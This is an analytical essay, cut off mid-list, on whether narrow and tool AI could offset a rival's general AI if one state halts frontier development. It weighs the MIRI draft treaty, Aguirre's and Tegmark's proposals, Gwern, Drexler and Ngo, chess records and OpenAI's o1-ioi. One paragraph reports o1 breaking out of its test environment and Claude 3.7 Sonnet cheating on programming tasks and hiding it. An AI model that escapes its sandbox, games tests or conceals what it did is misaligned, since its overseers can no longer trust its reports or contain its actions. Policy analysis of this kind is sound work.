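# Whether narrow and tool AI can make up for a rival's general AI when a state halts frontier development

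## What a halt would still permit, and what would count as an offset

Several groups of researchers and campaigners have drafted plans for states to stop building more capable general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can attempt almost any task a person can describe. Most of these groups fear that people would lose control of machines that outperform them at everything. The plans would all still allow specialised systems, such as programs that predict the shape of a protein or steer a car, and some would also keep today's chatbots running. If a rival state did not halt, a state that had halted would have to rely on whatever AI the halt allowed.

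Suppose two states are similar in size and wealth, and one of them, the halting state, stops training more capable general models. It keeps the models it already has, and its firms, laboratories and armed forces go on building software for tasks such as weather forecasting, drug design and drone guidance. The other state, the rival, carries on as before. Five years later, the rival has AI agents that can run a software project or a series of laboratory experiments for weeks with hardly any supervision. Could the halting state still keep intruders out of its power grid, hold a border, keep up in medicine and materials, and pay for all this from an economy that had not fallen far behind?

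People who draft halts mostly try to prevent this situation. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They propose a coalition led by both countries that would refuse AI chips to outsiders. As a last resort, it could attack facilities where someone was building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The physicist Anthony Aguirre also wants an international agreement, but an appendix to his *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives an example in which the United States acts first. It asks companies to stop the very largest training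 runs and warns other countries that it may lift the pause if they do not follow. The rival in the scenario is therefore a state that never joined an agreement and has its own chips, a state that joined and cheated, or a state that kept going when another halted alone.

### Narrow AI, tools and agents

A narrow AI is a system built for one task or domain. Aguirre adds that it needs retraining before it can do anything else. Such a system can still be powerful, and he lists Go, chess, poker and drone racing among the things at which AI is already superhuman.

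Tool AI is a looser term that describes how a system relates to the people who use it. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) defines it as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". By that definition, a self-driving car is a tool even though it acts on its own. Stricter writers use the term only for software that gives answers and leaves every action to a person. Narrow AI and tool AI overlap, but an autonomous drone is narrow without being a tool in the strict sense, and a chatbot that only answers questions is a tool without being narrow.

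A general agent can do many kinds of tasks and carry out long sequences of actions with little human direction. Researchers often measure such agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled person. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes further. Tegmark uses the term for AI that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human.

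### Parity and denial

An offset is a capability that makes up for an opponent's advantage of another kind. American defence planners have used the word since the Cold War, when they relied on nuclear weapons, and later precision-guided ones, to counter larger Soviet forces. The word can mean two different things, and people reason badly about narrow AI when they confuse the two.

Under the first standard, parity, the halting state has to match the overall value of what the rival's agents deliver, though it may do so by other means. Under the second, denial, it only has to keep the rival's advantage from being decisive. Suppose the rival's agents find software flaws ten times as fast as anyone in the halting state can. To reach parity, the halting state would need to find flaws at a similar rate or gain something of equal value elsewhere. For denial, it would need a power grid that stays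 up or recovers quickly, and enough ability to retaliate that an attack would do the rival more harm than good.

Denial is the easier standard to meet, and in defence it is usually the one that matters, since a state that cannot win a war may still be able to avoid losing it. It fits economics badly, because a halting state cannot block its rival's growth with a defensive system. What matters there is how wide the gap becomes and whether the poorer state can still pay for its defence. Science falls between defence and economics, since the halting state can use a cure that the rival publishes but not a new material that the rival keeps for its submarines.

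Both standards also need a time frame, because a halting state might meet them for two years and fail after ten. Early on, a lead in the laboratory overstates the rival's real advantage, because diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into everyday use across firms, agencies and armed forces, takes time. Later the gap may widen quickly. Scher and colleagues doubt that defensive technology would always keep pace with attackers who have advanced AI, which is one reason they want a halt that covers everyone.

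### Where the proposals draw the line

What the halting state has to work with depends heavily on whose halt it is.

Tegmark's test is whether developers can control a system. He would let a country develop AI tools at full speed if they meet national safety standards, much as regulators already approve drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its makers could give quantitative guarantees that they can control it, and for systems that might escape control the standards would cover development as well as sale. He sets no limit on computation. A general model short of human level could presumably pass if its developers showed that they controlled it, so a halting state might go on improving its general models for some time. The test would be hard to apply, because regulators would have to judge controllability before the system exists, and Scher and colleagues point out that no one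 can yet predict with confidence what a new model will be able to do before it is trained.

Aguirre thinks the acute danger lies in systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The chapter *How to not build AGI* in *Keep the Future Human* proposes that developers of such systems face strict liability for harm, in some cases personal and criminal. Developers of systems that lack one of the properties could claim a safe harbour, which means ordinary liability for fault. His examples are a personal assistant that is general and autonomous but weak, a self-driving car that is autonomous but narrow, and a highly capable general system that is largely unable to act by itself.

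Under that last example, the halting state could keep building stronger general models for analysis and advice, as long as they stayed passive.

Aguirre backs up his liability rules with hard caps on computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The number of FLOP used in training is a rough proxy for how capable a model will be. His caps start at 10^27 FLOP in total for any model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one, with reporting to a regulator from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. These limits are generous. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its own draft (2026), GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10^25 FLOP, and about 30 models had done so by 2025. Aguirre's cap on total computation is a hundred times higher, and his speed limit is roughly what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips deliver at full capacity. He concedes that a cap is a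 blunt instrument, and that unless it is quite low it probably would not prevent AGI powerful enough to do serious harm. The caps are mainly meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. In a later chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he expects that companies under the caps would invest in making smaller systems better and more specialised, and that the industry would remain enormous.

The campaign group ControlAI would decide what to permit by what a system can do. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years while states set up international institutions and a science of safe AI. It sets four conditions: no AIs that improve other AIs, none that can break out of the environment they run in, none whose behaviour has no known bounds, and a limit on general intelligence. Developers of models over a certain size would also need a licence. Two of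 the conditions directly affect a possible offset. Read strictly, the first would stop a halting state from using its AI to build better narrow AI, and the second might rule out a highly capable automated hacker, even one that only tested the state's own networks. One reader objected that the rule against AIs improving AIs would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter, and the authors replied by pointing to the definition in the policy that would enforce it.

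The MIRI team uses computation and method to define what a halt would permit. It would cap training at 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's ceiling. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has the same cap but begins regulation at 10^21 FLOP, while the MIRI draft begins at 10^22.

### The MIRI draft in detail

The second and fourth articles of the draft contain the limits on training compute. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and runs below 10^22 would not. Post-training, which covers any further training of a finished model, would have its own limit of 10^23 FLOP.

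| Computation in one run | Rule | Well-known narrow models in the range (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval | AlphaFold 2 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, listed techniques only | GraphCast (near the lower edge), AlphaFold 3 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, unless the coalition grants a carve-out | ESM3 (just over), Evo 2 |
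| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | |

Owners may keep up to 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside monitored facilities. In 2025 a set of that size cost about $500,000, and MIRI compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. How far would it get? One H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second (990 TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen of them at half their peak speed manage

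16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in a little under 15 days and 10^24 in about four years. Scher and colleagues arrive at 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which the chip runs twice as fast. Either way, an unmonitored laboratory can cross the lower threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the upper one.

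The last column of the table gives rough estimates based on the hardware, training times and model sizes that the developers have published. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, on 128 processor cores for about eleven days. That is less than 10^22 FLOP even if the cores never idled, so a university could repeat the run without telling anyone. GraphCast, a weather model from the same company, trained on 32 newer processors for about four weeks and used one to two times 10^22. AlphaFold 3, which also handles the other molecules that proteins bind to, needed several times 10^22 and would require approval. The largest version of ESM3, a model that generates new proteins, used slightly more than 10^24. Evo 2, which reads and writes DNA sequences, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The usual rule of thumb (six operations per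 parameter per letter) gives 2.2 × 10^24. Errors in these estimates matter for GraphCast and ESM3, which are close to a threshold, but hardly matter for the other models.

The largest biology models would therefore fall under the ban despite their narrow subject, because a threshold in FLOP applies equally to a genome model and a chatbot. The draft also requires everyone to assume that an unauthorised run over the limits aims at superintelligence, whatever its real purpose.

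Paragraph 4 of Article IV allows the coalition's technical body to exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general deems safe. An exemption can let a developer exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or give runs in the middle band a presumption of approval. A protein or genome model looks like a strong candidate on medical grounds, though its usefulness for designing pathogens might count against it. The United States and China also sit on the executive council, and each can veto an exemption. A sister text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits, but its council of fifteen grants exemptions by a two-thirds vote, so no single state can block one.

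Before a training run in the middle band starts, the developer must hand over the training code and an estimate of the computation, and let the technical body's staff examine the data under supervision. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be physically present and approve in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause if it sees something worrying. The sister text is again more relaxed. Its article on training has no whitelist, and 30 days without a response counts as approval.

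Article VIII restricts research on training methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper, on training spread over unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips or better ways of making them. The technical body could allow some of this work under supervision and would ban the rest outright. The drafters explicitly encourage research on particular applications, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as it does not advance general abilities.

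For a halting state with a rival outside the agreement, these research limits could matter more than the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If the rival kept up that pace for five years, it would need 243 times less computation, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what once took about 2.4 × 10^26. The trend may not last, and it describes general models better than narrow ones. Still, the halting state would have given up most of that gain, along with five years of better chips, and its larger narrow models could use only the methods on the list.

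### Military AI

The draft contains no article on military AI. It neither forbids autonomous weapons nor exempts them, and its examples of carve-outs are all civilian. Article VII does allow sensitive facilities, including military data centres, to have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. The notes explain that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, even of computers unrelated to AI, but the coalition would still need assurance that no one was training forbidden models at these facilities. A separate appendix on how states might work up to an agreement suggests that the United States and China begin with a pledge not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against each other's critical infrastructure.

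The general rules therefore apply to armed forces too. An army could train a small targeting model for a drone without permission if the training used less than 10^22 FLOP. A larger model, such as one that fuses radar, satellite and acoustic data over a whole front, might exceed that limit, and the American army would then need the written consent of a Chinese inspector who had seen the code. Either side seems unlikely to accept this for weapons. A country that halted alone could write its own rules and drop the consent requirement, but it would lack the coalition that is supposed to stop the rival.

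The other two proposals are more permissive of military AI. Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI because, he argues, commanders do not want to lose control of their weapons. Aguirre expects national security agencies to help make AI tools secure, and sees such tools as a source of defence and national power. An autonomous but narrow weapon seems to fit his safe harbour as well as a self-driving car does, although he does not make the comparison.

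### The models a state already has

The halting state would have more than narrow systems. Under the MIRI draft, it could keep using pre-halt models, meaning general-purpose models trained before the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues name running existing versions of ChatGPT as a legitimate use of AI chips. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these are open for anyone to download, so no treaty could withdraw them.

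A state could also adapt old models. Developers could use post-training of up to 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, to turn an old general model into a specialist in, say, military logistics or code review. For post-training above 10^22 FLOP, they would need the same approvals as for a new model. The drafters also expect that someone could discover a way of prompting that makes an old model perform much better, and they want the technical body to watch for it. They would, however, ban research on algorithms that raise general capability when a model runs.

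The halting state would also keep its data centres, under monitoring, and could run as many copies of its old models as the chips allow. If it abandoned the halt, a training run on 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in under three hours. That gives it some leverage over a rival, though it would restart with old algorithms.

A state that halts would compete using frozen general models, new narrow systems and its own people against a rival whose general agents keep improving. How well it does depends greatly on when it halted. A state that halted in 2023 would have kept something like GPT-4, while one that halts later keeps more capable models. Open models guarantee the halting state a minimum level of capability, but they give it no advantage over the rival, which can download them too.

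A state that halts later will have stronger models, but it may be less free to use them. The MIRI draft leaves the use of old models fairly free on the grounds that, as of August 2025, existing AIs were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Once a model can do substantial AI research or could cause a catastrophe in use, the draft holds that governments must control its use as well as its training, with more invasive inspection.

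## The arguments of Gwern, Drexler and Tegmark

People were arguing about whether tools could keep up with agents years before anyone drafted a treaty. The essayist who writes as Gwern expects tools to fall behind. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks enough specialised systems together could do whatever a general agent does. Tegmark thinks general AI would add too little to justify its dangers. Only Tegmark was writing mainly about rival states, but all three arguments bear on how a state that halts development would fare.

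### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern uses "tool" in the strict sense of software that only answers questions. He argues that agents beat such tools at acting and, less obviously, at learning and reasoning.

His example for acting is a trading algorithm with a human overseer. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much faster the whole process can get. If the person takes up a share h of the original time and the machine's part becomes s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

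1 / (h + (1 − h)/s),

which can never exceed 1/h. When the person accounts for half the delay, a machine a hundred times as fast makes the pair only 1.98 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast one would only double their speed. A competitor who drops the human check has no such ceiling. People also add errors. In chess contests where a person and a program play as a team, Gwern writes, victories from around 2007 came increasingly from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

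How much this disadvantages a halting state depends on h. In trading or missile defence, a human check can take up most of the time available. An afternoon's review adds little delay to a year of engineering work, at least until machines can do that work in a day.

The argument about learning starts from the fact that some examples are more informative than others. Suppose an engineer wants to know at what temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, a new alloy fails. A program that receives test results at random temperatures needs on the order of a thousand of them to find the answer to within a degree. A program that chooses its own tests can start at 500, discard the half of the range where the answer cannot be, and repeat, which takes about ten tests. Gwern cites similar theoretical results, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to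 roughly log(1/ε).

His best-known case is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that no human game had contained. Programs that only studied human games could go badly wrong when an opponent played moves too poor for any person to have tried, because their data contained no replies to them. Gwern extends the idea to almost every choice in machine learning, including how long a program should think about a question, which settings to train it with and how to design the network. He admits that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computation, but he expects their lead to grow as tasks get harder.

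AlphaGo, however, is a narrow system, as are most of the programs in Gwern's examples, which act only by picking training pictures, tuning settings or moving a robot arm. A halt that lets narrow systems act in their own field, as Aguirre's would, loses little of this advantage. The argument about learning is therefore a strong one against software that is only allowed to answer questions, but a much weaker one against narrow AI in general. Some halts would still limit this advantage. ControlAI's rule against AIs that improve other AIs might forbid a program that designs networks, and the MIRI draft would allow only listed techniques in larger training runs.

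Gwern also thinks that users will keep pushing tools towards agency. When YouTube switched from a system that predicted the next video to one that learned from the longer-term effects of its recommendations, the work's lead author called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason: if someone asks a capable planning tool for the best way to reach a goal, the best plan may well be to have the tool itself pursue that goal. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the shift. A halt would be such a law, but the state would have to resist the pressure towards agency for as long as the halt lasted.

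### The intelligence forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that agency contributes much of the intelligence in large models. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, Barak (2023) compares them to forklifts, which have no aims of their own but let a driver move more than a champion strongwoman can. A GPT model, the type behind ChatGPT, gets most of its ability from the single task of predicting how a text continues. Barak estimates that this training uses 99.9% of the computation, and that a small amount of further training turns the predictor into a chatbot or an agent.

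He reasons that a program that picks its own experiments learns more from each one but has to act and wait for the result, while a predictor can work through trillions of words that already exist. No one could match that quantity by having a model act and wait for rewards. The 99.9% estimate dates from 2023 and is probably too high for the newest models, because developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the outcome.

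If Barak is roughly right, a halting state's old models are quite valuable, because nearly all the training is already done. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the remaining 0.1% is 10^23 FLOP, exactly the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. For a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, it would be about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, too little to need approval. The state could therefore adapt many of its old predictors to new work, and even turn them into agents if its rules allowed it.

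But Barak also holds that intelligence rises steadily with the computation spent on a model, and under the MIRI draft only the rival could keep building bigger predictors. His argument is much more favorable to a halting state under Aguirre's rules, which let developers scale passive general models up to 10^27 FLOP.

Even then, the state would give something up. Barak says he is not claiming that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits as agents, and he expects people to build AIs that drive, trade and write code. One of his critics replied that a predictor "can very easily be turned into an agent", and that competition pushes developers to do it. This would help a halting state if the halt collapsed, because it could quickly turn its large passive models into agents. For the same reason, other countries might not believe that it had halted at all.

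### Drexler's services

Gwern also takes an argument against special-purpose software from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An economy contains an enormous number of tasks, and many would change before anyone had written programs for them all. A general system could learn the new tasks.

Drexler (2019) answers this in *Reframing Superintelligence* by describing a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which each system performs a bounded task. A translation service, for instance, takes in a text, returns it in another language and stops. It may contain extensive knowledge of chemistry and history, because that improves its translations, but it uses this knowledge only to translate. The collection as a whole is general because some of the services build new ones for new tasks.

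Drexler's case depends on automating that development. He argues that AI will gradually automate human tasks of every kind, and that building AI consists of such tasks, so AI will gradually automate it too. He breaks the work into interpreting a request, suggesting designs, asking for clarification, building and testing a system, monitoring it and upgrading it. By 2019 programs could already search for better network designs and training settings, though people had to define where to search. Drexler expected fundamental advances to need human insight for some time.

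He also answers the objection that human overseers are too slow. Speed is often critical in tactical actions, he argues, but quality matters more in strategic planning, and a system that could make excellent decisions could just as well suggest excellent options. People could guide and monitor automated research from outside its fastest loop. If so, a state that kept people in charge would lose little in planning and procurement. The delay would matter mainly in combat and network defence, where the state could use narrow systems that act by themselves.

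Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, was not convinced. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

He argues that many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his critique, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on unrelated background knowledge, and he could not see how anyone would split that work between an understanding service and an essay-writing service. People also use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed the same faculties, it would be more efficient to merge them, and the result would look like a general agent. Something would also have to choose and combine the services for each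 new task, which would require broad knowledge and long-term planning. Firms would drop the humans who no longer improved on the machines' advice, including chief executives.

Ngo agreed with Drexler that AI services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman general system. They differed mainly over what happens later. Ngo expected unified agents to overtake the services because their internal structure would be more efficient. If he is right, a state that halts frontier development could use services to offset a rival's general AI for some years, but not after unified agents overtake them.

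Four years after his report, Drexler judged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that the report's abstract model had fitted the facts quite well, although large language models had gone far from anything he had anticipated. His verdict seems a little generous. Companies do sell these models as services that answer a request and stop, much as he described. But one model now translates, writes code and gives legal advice, which is closer to Ngo's point about shared faculties than to a collection of specialists.

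A halt might not allow the automated development that Drexler relies on. ControlAI's rule against AIs that improve other AIs, read strictly, would forbid the core of it. Aguirre's liability rules reflect his worry about systems that are general, highly capable and autonomous, and a development service could be all three. Its owners could make people approve each step, but that would bring back the delay that automation avoids. Tegmark would presumably ask for proof that the developers controlled the whole process.

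The MIRI draft requires no permission for training runs below 10^22 FLOP, so a pre-halt model that writes good code could produce thousands of small specialised systems. But the draft's research limits would keep that model from getting much better, and its controls on use could restrict a model that was already good at AI research. This would cut off the loop Drexler had in mind, in which AI systems build new systems that are even better at developing AI. The halting state could still have a wide range of AI services, but the model developing them would stay at roughly the same level while the rival's kept improving.

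### Tegmark against the entente

Tegmark wrote *The Hopium Wars* to argue against the "entente" strategy that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would turn its lead, "even just a temporary one", into robust military superiority and share the benefits of AI with other countries in exchange for their support. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing and accepted the same bargain.

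Amodei's plan works only if countries without powerful AI cannot offset the coalition's advantage, at least while its lead lasts. A democracy that halted frontier development while an autocracy raced ahead would be in the position Amodei intends for the coalition's enemies.

Tegmark expects someone to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, so that whoever won the race would lose power to the machines along with everyone else. He therefore argues that a government that understood the danger would stop its own companies out of self-interest, whatever other countries did. He does not claim that tools would defeat a rival's AGI, but he thinks the government would lose little by stopping, because tools can supply almost everything people now hope to get from AI. *The Hopium Wars* cites the AI research that had just won a Nobel Prize for its medical promise, along with self-driving cars,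 energy technology and customised education. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, also recommends "game-changing Tool AI" for defence. These examples show that tools are valuable, but they don't show that AGI would add little, because Tegmark does not estimate the value of either.

Readers of the essay first objected to its definition of tools as AI that people can control. One commenter said this begs the question, because it is easy to show that people can control AlphaFold, which works in one small domain, but far from clear that they can control an assistant that manages someone's daily life. Another said the definition also covers autonomous agents, so the advice amounts to building AI safely. Tegmark answered that the burden of proof would lie with the developers.

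Another commenter thought the plan was uncompetitive and asked where it would fit o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released the month before. The commenter said nobody seemed able to give confident quantitative guarantees for such a model, let alone its successors, and asked whether the West should therefore abandon that whole line of development. Tegmark's reply addressed a different point. The commenter's question matters a great deal for a halting state, because if the strongest general models cannot pass the test, the state's tools are much weaker than the essay suggests.

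A commenter also warned that a harmless assistant could help someone build a dangerous system. Tegmark agreed that reasonable standards would ban fully unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones, which would again narrow the halting state's options. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that Tegmark heads, has since gone further. In September 2026 its director of policy, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once, and such limits could easily cover Drexler's automated development.

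One commenter asked what the United States should do if China plainly refused to cooperate, and could see only two choices, to build AGI first or to hope that China would change course. Tegmark repeated that self-interest would hold both governments back once their leaders understood the stakes. Others doubted this, arguing that a government might accept a risk of losing control if it feared its enemy more, and that it could enforce strict standards for civilian products while secretly pursuing AGI for its armed forces.

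Tegmark's answer does not address the possibility that a rival takes the gamble and wins. In another reply he imagines both powers building ever stronger but controllable "tool AGI" while mutual nuclear deterrence keeps either from trying to conquer the other. This offset by denial would give the United States a third choice, if deterrence also held against a rival whose AI was not confined to tools.

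### A rival can have both

The simplest objection to the idea that narrow tools can make up for a rival's general AI is that a rival with general agents can also use every narrow tool. The halting state picks the best option its tools allow, while the rival can pick from those same options and everything its agents make possible. Adding options never makes the best one worse. Gwern gives a version of this argument as a "trivial proof": an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so it can match any tool and sometimes beat it.

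The halting state might even help its rival. According to *LLMs as a planning overhang*, progress in tools speeds up agents when they arrive. A state that published or sold its best planning software would supply components for its rival's agents.

The logic is sound, but it assumes that both states have the same resources to spend on each option and use what they have equally well, and that the extra options do the rival no harm. It also doesn't establish how big the rival's advantage is. That advantage could be offset in four ways.

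The halting state could put more resources into tools than its rival does. Suppose each state has 100 units of chips and engineers, and the rival puts 70 into general agents. The halting state can put all 100 into narrow systems, against the rival's 30. This should give it a lead in particular fields. But the rival presumably chose its split because it expected more from agents, so the halting state reaches parity this way only if the rival misjudged. A lead in the right field, such as air defence, may be enough for denial. The advantage shrinks if the rival's agents are good at building narrow tools, or if the halt caps the computation allowed for large narrow models.

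The halting state could also put its tools to better use. Suppose the rival's systems are three times as valuable wherever they are used, but are used in only a tenth of its economy, while the halting state uses ordinary tools in half of its own. The rival then gets 0.3 units of value for every 0.5 that the halting state gets. A country that no longer expects a much better model next year may find it easier to retrain staff and rebuild procedures around the one it has. But the rival can catch up as its firms and agencies learn to use its systems, and AI agents that need little supervision may spread faster than tools that every worker has to learn.

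Alternatively, the extra value of generality may level off, because Amdahl's law applies to the rival too. If designing a drug takes a fifth of the time needed to bring it to patients and trials take the rest, an agent that designs drugs instantly makes the whole process only 1.25 times as fast. Where slow physical steps take most of the time, a good narrow tool may capture most of the available gain. Tegmark and Drexler both expect general agents to add little, while Gwern expects their advantage to grow as tasks become harder and more valuable. The answer probably differs from field to field. The research institute RAND has built a growth model that compares the two paths for the economy as a whole.

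Finally, the rival may be unable to use its general AI safely. Gwern assumes in his proof that an agent can learn when not to act, and developers have already had trouble with this. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid it. A rival that distrusts its agents has to confine them and have people check their work, which slows it down as much as using tools slows the halting state. If it lets them loose anyway, it may also harm the halting state, since a self-spreading program or a new pathogen would cross the border. The halting state has no influence over any of this, and this kind of offset disappears if the rival's engineers learn to control their agents.

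## Chess, programming and mathematics: specialised programs against general models

Contests are the easiest place to measure how much general AI adds, because every entrant faces the same task and scoring rules. Specialised chess programs are still far ahead of general models. In programming and mathematics, developers relied on specialised systems for some of their best contest results in 2024, but general models have since surpassed those results.

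### Chess engines and language models

A chess engine does nothing but play chess. The strongest, Stockfish, searches through millions of positions a second and uses a small neural network to evaluate them. Leela Chess Zero examines far fewer positions but has a much larger network, which learned from games the program played against itself. Elo ratings measure how strong players and programs are. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect a share of

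1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the points. On 19 April 2026 Stockfish had a rating of 3652 and Leela 3444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), so Stockfish would take about 77% of the points in a match. These ratings come from games between engines and aren't comparable with those of human players.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rates general models on the scale of Lichess, a popular chess website. Each model played 32 games against eight engines of varying strength. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, while the median grandmaster is rated 2730. QUEEN, a small model the researchers built for chess, reached 2697 with about a thousandth as many parameters as the large general models. By the formula above, it would score 97% of the points against Sol. Thirty-two games is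 a small sample, and QUEEN's rating once fell by 105 points between two rounds of training, but its lead over either general model is several times larger than that.

General models are at least catching up with people. Kolasani and colleagues tested language models for *LLM CHESS* (2025), and the best one, OpenAI's o3, scored about 758 on a different scale. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, and one of these may already be stronger.

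A halting state could build something like QUEEN. Its chess knowledge comes from a Leela network, which the researchers connected to a small open language model. When they took the network out of an early version, the rating fell from 1782 to 514 and the program lost every game. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to write the first 15,000 sample explanations, but a variant that started from templates based on Stockfish's old hand-written rules did better at the same stage of training (2497 against 2346). QUEEN was weaker than Sol at explaining chess ideas, scoring 2.76 out of 5 against Sol's 3.61, although Sol was the judge.

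### People and engines as a team

Chess engines overtook nearly all human players about twenty years ago. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (The New York Review of Books) that a $50 program for a home PC would crush most grandmasters. But a person and an engine working together, which players called a centaur, had a reputation for beating either one alone.

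The best records of people playing chess with computer help come from eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, which allowed any such help. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a stronger engine from 2013 to compare these games with an equal number of performances by computers alone from the same years. The human-computer teams took 42 of the top 50 places when ranked by how often they chose the move the 2013 engine rated best, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by the average size of their errors. The human players seem to have improved on the computers' play, but by less than their reputation suggests.

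Much of the human contribution lay in deciding which engine to trust when two disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes how this stopped being useful once engines were strong enough. Choosing between engines became worthwhile again later, when their designs differed greatly, but by then a program made the choice.

People remained useful for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes how that usefulness declined in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with a prepared twelfth move that appeared to lose a piece at low search depth. In the world final, which began in 2020, he took the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. According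 to a press report on Slashdot, 119 of the 136 games in that final were draws. The next final ended in 2025 with ten joint champions.

Some players still see a role for people. One former highly ranked player argues in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* that people can search opening books for mistakes that engines don't easily spot, and can compare several engines. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* also describes opening research as joint work between humans and engines. But so many games are now drawn that this work rarely wins one. The human advantage was already fading in fast play by the late 2000s, but lasted until roughly 2020 in correspondence chess.

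Gwern once put the useful life of any such partnership between person and machine at under ten years. avturchin (2018) posted the claim on the forum LessWrong in *Gwern about centaurs*, and one reader doubted that it would generalise from games in which both players see everything and have few options. The objection is a good one, because a chess engine has all the relevant information on the board, while a general planning a campaign or an engineer choosing a material usually knows something that the software does not. People should therefore stay useful for longer in such work, though the chess record gives no figure for how long.

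That record counts against parity more than against denial. A person who adds nothing to an engine's strength can still use it to hold a draw, given enough time and no mistakes in entering moves. But in correspondence chess both players have the same engines. A halting state would be more like a player using 2017 engines against 2023 engines, and many contests between states have no equivalent of a draw. Chess also doesn't measure the main benefit of supervision, which is that a person can stop a harmful action.

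### Programming: o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a system that engineers had specialised by hand with a more general successor. The test was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), in which secondary-school students have ten hours to solve six problems worth a total of 600 points. Entrants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and only their best score on each part of a problem counts.

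The specialised system, o1-ioi, began as o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI trained it further on programming problems and built a procedure for choosing what to submit:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks and have the model write 10,000 programs for each one.
2. Have the model write 256 test inputs, along with checks that the inputs obey the rules of the problem.
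3. Run all the programs on these inputs and group those that give identical outputs.
4. Rank the groups by a learned score, with penalties for failed tests and for earlier submissions from the same group.
5. Submit the best program from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

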